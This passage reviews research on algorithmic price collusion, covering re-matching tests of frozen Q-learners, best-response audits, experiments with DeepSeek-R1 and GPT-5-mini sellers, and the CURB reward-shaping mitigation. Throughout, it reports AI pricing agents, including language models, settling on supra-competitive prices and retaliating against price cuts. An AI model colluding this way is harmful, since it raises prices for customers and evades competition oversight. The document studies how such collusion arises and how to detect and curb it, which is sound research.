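Two agents that cooperate may each have a policy that would work with other partners, or they may have learned to cooperate only with each other. Forcing one of them to deviate can't show which is true if the tester only studies agents that trained together. In a re-matching test, the tester pairs each trained agent with one it has never played and checks whether they still cooperate.

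### Learning on and learning off

Calvano and colleagues re-matched their Q-learners but let them keep learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* that the outcome index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. The recovery shows that newly paired agents can learn to collude again, but it obscures how much each agent carried over from its earlier training.

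Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn switched off learning in a market with 20 possible prices and paired agents from training runs that differed only in their random numbers. On average, prices fell back to competitive levels. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, meaning that each agent's policy was fitted too closely to its training partner. Collusion did survive a change of partner when agents could remember only their own last price. But such agents can't respond to a rival's price cut, so cooperation that survives a change of partner may involve no enforcement.

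Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen test on a larger scale, training 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million periods each in the 15-price market of Calvano and colleagues. They calculated the outcome index from prices instead of profits.

| Partner of the frozen agent | Outcome index |
|---|---|
| Its training partner | 0.669 |
| A stranger from another run | 0.134 |
| A stranger whose own pair had settled at the same price | 0.138 |
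| Nine scripted opponents, on average | 0.155 |

The second row averages 2,000 random matchings, each started from all 225 possible pairs of prices. The third row rules out the simplest explanation, that the strangers had got used to different prices, because even an opponent that always charged the monopoly price raised the index only to 0.22.

### The same response to a price rise

The frozen pairs passed the original test of punishment. When one agent had to cut its price for one period, its training partner lowered its own price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by 0.30 on average. In 98% of pairs, both agents then returned to their old prices or price cycle. The cut lost money in 92% of pairs. In a market of 100 customers, it gained 3.5 on average in the first period and lost 20.8 afterwards.

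The researchers then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. This hurts only that agent, yet in 960 pairs the partner cut its own price in response, to about 1.51 on average, before both returned to normal. Epivent and Lambin (2024) had already found price wars after price rises in the same market. They also found that agents restricted to prices below the competitive level punished increases towards it.

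Prices return after a disturbance partly for a mechanical reason. Once learning stops, each of the 225 possible price pairs leads to exactly one next pair, so play must eventually settle at a fixed price pair or repeat a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of agents, every starting point led to the same fixed price pair or cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested pairs of agents whose tables they had filled at random. After a forced price cut, these agents returned to their old prices 70% of the time and took 14 periods, while trained agents returned 99% of the time and took 5. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but prices would often have returned without it.

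### What the best deviation would earn

A forced price cut lasts one period, and then the deviator goes back to its own policy. If that policy responds poorly to what happens next, the cut can lose money even though a better plan would have made money.

Suppose a tit-for-tat player and a Pavlov player have been cooperating, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. Continued cooperation is worth 30 to each. If the tester makes the tit-for-tat player defect once, the two players never both cooperate again. The tit-for-tat player earns 5, 0 and 1 in a repeating cycle, for a discounted total of 21.4, so defecting appears worse than cooperating. But if it defected in every round, it would alternate between earning 5 and 1, for a discounted total of 31.1.

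An exact best-response calculation finds the best plan by fixing the partner's policy, f, which gives the partner's next price in any situation s. The deviator chooses a price p, earns π(p, f(s)), and moves to the situation (p, f(s)). The value of playing as well as possible from s is

V(s) = max over p of [π(p, f(s)) + δV(p, f(s))].

One way to solve this is to start with a value of 0 for every situation, calculate the right-hand side for all of them, and repeat with the new values until they stop changing. Against the Pavlov player, only two situations matter, whether the last two moves matched or differed:

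V(matched) = max[3 + 0.9V(matched), 5 + 0.9V(differed)]

V(differed) = max[0.9V(differed), 1 + 0.9V(matched)].

The solution is 31.1 and 28.9, and defecting is the best choice in both situations. Unlike the regret audit, this calculation accounts for the partner's reactions.

In the pricing game, the best plan earned on average 17.5% more than the agent's learned policy, and up to 93.7% more. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response, and only one pair had both agents doing so. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try the profitable deviations.

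This seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that both agents were playing best responses in about half of the sessions, with an average possible gain of 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier measure as covering only a single price change, after which the agent resumes its old policy. They also trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, and the best plan still gained 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show how common such gains were in the original experiment.

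Den Boer and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a rival's price cut, a return to the old prices and a loss for the deviator can all occur without a punishment scheme or an equilibrium. They argued that a proper test must consider every possible deviation by one seller, and they listed them all for a game with two prices. With 15 prices the list would be far too long, so the exact calculation is useful.

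### The case for punishment

The response to price rises is weaker evidence against punishment than it looks, because a punishment scheme in the theory of repeated games may punish any departure from the prescribed path of play, including a generous one. Returning to the same outcome from every situation doesn't rule out deterrence either. Two Pavlov players return to mutual cooperation from all four situations in the prisoner's dilemma, and at some payoffs their response makes defection unprofitable.

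Another of the audit's tests paired the trained agents with an opponent playing grim trigger, with both sides starting at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut the opponent and set off permanent retaliation. But the agents were frozen, so they couldn't learn how the opponent would respond. An agent that punished every departure from its own usual prices might also have undercut the opponent because the starting price was unfamiliar.

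Calvano and colleagues have other evidence, since their agents' profits fell sharply when the agents had no memory or cared little about the future. A competitor would need to know its partner's whole policy to find the best deviation. One that just tried a lower price for a day would usually lose money and might give up.

So the agents' reactions discourage simple price cuts, but they don't provide the enforcement that Harrington's definition of collusion requires, because a better-planned deviation is still profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote working punishment policies by hand in tables of the same size as the agents', so table size isn't what prevents enforcement.

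The researchers suspect that the agents' exploration fades too early. The agents then spend nearly all their time around their usual prices and hardly update the rest of the table, so their responses to anything unusual are close to untrained. This would also explain the failure with strangers. To test this, they spread the same amount of training over more possible prices, and the index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues reported 0.70 with 100 prices, but they let their agents learn until they settled, so some of the drop may come from stopping early.

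### What re-matching can miss

An agent that recognises its partner may cooperate only with that partner. The Southampton helpers sacrificed themselves for their leader and defected against strangers, and the poker colluders of Mazrooei and colleagues played honestly unless both were at the table. People designed these agents to collude, yet re-matching them with new partners would make their cooperation disappear, as it did with the Q-learners.

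| Agent | With its usual partner | With a stranger | Does it deter defection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Cooperates | Cooperates | No |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates | Cooperates if the stranger does | Yes, if the stranger is patient |
| Southampton helper | Cooperates with its leader | Defects | No |
| Q-learner in the pricing game | Keeps prices high | Prices near the competitive level | Only simple price cuts |

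Pairing agents with new partners shows whether their cooperation depends on the partner, but not why. Hanabi agents also fail with unfamiliar partners, but their private conventions harm nobody.

Deliberate recognition probably doesn't explain the Q-learners' cooperation. They remember only the last pair of prices, so they can retain the result of a handshake and act on it later only by encoding it in the prices they go on charging. Language models that receive a long history of play don't have this limit. To look for a handshake, a tester could record the partner's opening moves and have a stranger repeat them. If the agent cooperates with the stranger after this opening but not after others that are just as cooperative, it is probably responding to a handshake.

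### When the agents differ

Competing firms are unlikely to use agents with identical instructions, data and software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how such differences affect language models in the market of Calvano and colleagues. Most agents were copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents a discount factor of 0. Each row of the table covers ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. The monopoly price in this market is 31% above the competitive price.

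| Two sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% |

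Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents make collusion fragile, except for differences in model size. When a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the larger tended to set a stable price and the smaller learned to follow it, although they took more than twice as long to settle as two models of the same size.

The experiments don't separate the effect of pairing two different agents from the effect of the change that made them different. A patient agent paired with a short-sighted one ended up about halfway between the pair of patient agents and the pair of short-sighted ones, as expected if each agent's instruction moved prices by a fixed amount. The experiments also didn't include a pair in which neither seller could see the other's past prices, so the fall to 7% could come from having less information in the market.

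Another possible explanation for the frozen Q-learner's result is that it had trained with a different partner. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiment, frozen Q-learners facing strangers of their own kind had an index of 0.134, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53. That is close to the first result's 1.51, which is the lower of the two sellers' final prices, so a stranger may be enough to break the collusion, whatever its algorithm.

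Three patient agents charged 2.00, which is exactly the price that would maximise their joint profit. The price fell to 1.63 with four agents and 1.51 with five. Keppo and colleagues describe 1.51 as 3% above the competitive level, but they use the competitive price for two sellers. With the same demand formula, five competing sellers would charge about 1.31, so 1.51 is about 15% above the competitive price.

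A smaller experiment with GPT-5-mini shows why a lower price isn't always a sign of weaker collusion. Two patient copies charged an average of 2.31, far above the monopoly price. When one copy was short-sighted instead, the average fell to 2.00. In a market of 100 customers, two sellers would earn a joint profit of 48 if both charged 2.31, and 67, almost the monopoly profit, if both charged 2.00. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one therefore helped customers, but it probably also brought the sellers closer to full collusion.

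### Choosing a policy at deployment

A firm can choose which trained policy to put on the market and how quickly that policy keeps learning. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, treat this choice as a game of its own. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in pairs and picked out three groups:

- less colluding policies, which earned little with their training partner
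- colluding policies, which earned a lot with their partner but little against an opponent playing a best response
- robust colluding policies, which earned a lot against both.

The researchers combined these with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.5, ran 10,000 rounds between agents that had not trained together, and looked for choices from which neither firm would gain by switching.

With equal costs of 1, in one such equilibrium both firms chose a colluding policy and the fastest learning rate, and the outcome index reached about 0.70. In another, the firms randomised between colluding and robust policies, and the index reached about 0.50. Strangers that keep learning can therefore rebuild much of the collusion, even though strangers with frozen policies can earn less than the competitive profit. At one price change every 15 minutes, 10,000 rounds take about three and a half months.

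This depended on the agents' expectations. The researchers had rescaled the tables so that every agent initially expected collusive profits. When firms could also choose more pessimistic tables, both chose robust policies with pessimistic tables and colluded less. When one firm's cost was 1 and the other's 0.8, collusion didn't last, because the lower-cost firm did best with a less collusive policy. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 0.76 when one firm's cost was twice the other's, but their firms couldn't choose their policies.

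Luo and colleagues found no credible threats in the trained pairs, which agrees with the audit of frozen policies. Their equilibria hold only among the policies they let firms choose from, so a firm that could choose any policy might do better with a different one.

With GPT-5-mini, some cooperation carried over to new partners. Copies with no earlier games in their prompt mostly charged the competitive price unless play began at high prices. Copies given a record of games against tit-for-tat or a robust colluding Q-learner came close to full collusion with new partners. Those with the tit-for-tat record were also given a hint to predict the other seller's strategy and adapt to it. They could restore cooperation after a long spell of competition by repeatedly offering high prices. These games had only four possible prices and lasted 50 rounds, so it is unclear whether the habit would last.

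### What would bring prices down

If collusion belongs to the pair, breaking up the pair should lower prices, whether by a new competitor, a change of software or retraining from scratch. But the effect may be temporary. Luo and colleagues note that in earlier studies collusion re-emerged after roughly 40,000 rounds, or about 14 months at one price change every 15 minutes. Their own agents needed far fewer rounds.

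Instructions may work faster for language models. Keppo and colleagues told copies of GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without saying how, and in three of four conditions prices fell to about 1.04, which is barely above cost and lower than competition would push them. But a regulator can't easily check what a firm's prompt contains.

Another approach is to stop agents from learning to retaliate. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a method called CURB, short for Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection. It changes the payoff from which agent j learns to

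payoff − λ × D,

where D is the total variation distance between j's moves after the other agent cooperated and its moves after the other agent defected. If j charges a high price 90% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, D is 0.7. If j ignores what the other agent did, D is 0. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, for two players and a large enough λ, no equilibrium that relies on punishment can be a stable end point of learning. This doesn't guarantee competitive prices, because two agents that always charged the monopoly price would not be reacting to each other and so would incur no penalty. The method therefore also trains each agent on invented experiences in which it defects and the others keep cooperating.

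In the pricing game, combining the penalty at λ = 0.2 with the invented experiences reduced the outcome index from 0.88 to almost 0. The penalty alone at the same λ reduced it only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly changed it. After training with the penalty alone at λ = 0.5, an agent no longer responded when the researchers forced the other agent to cut its price.

The proof doesn't cover these results. The researchers measured profits as a share of the monopoly profit. On that scale, the proof requires λ to be at least about 1 in this market, but they used at most 0.5. They also assume that Q-learners collude through punishment, and the audit of frozen policies is evidence against this. The penalty could still work on these agents, because it applies to any reaction to a rival's price cut, whether or not the reaction is a proper punishment.

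Coupled learners are a harder case because they don't condition on their rivals' prices, so the penalty has nothing to act on. The invented experiences might help, because they show what an untried price could earn, but Sivachandran and Paleja didn't test this. A seller would also have little reason to install CURB voluntarily. In a market of 100 customers, a fall in the index from 0.88 to 0 would cost each of two sellers about 10 per period, almost a third of its profit.
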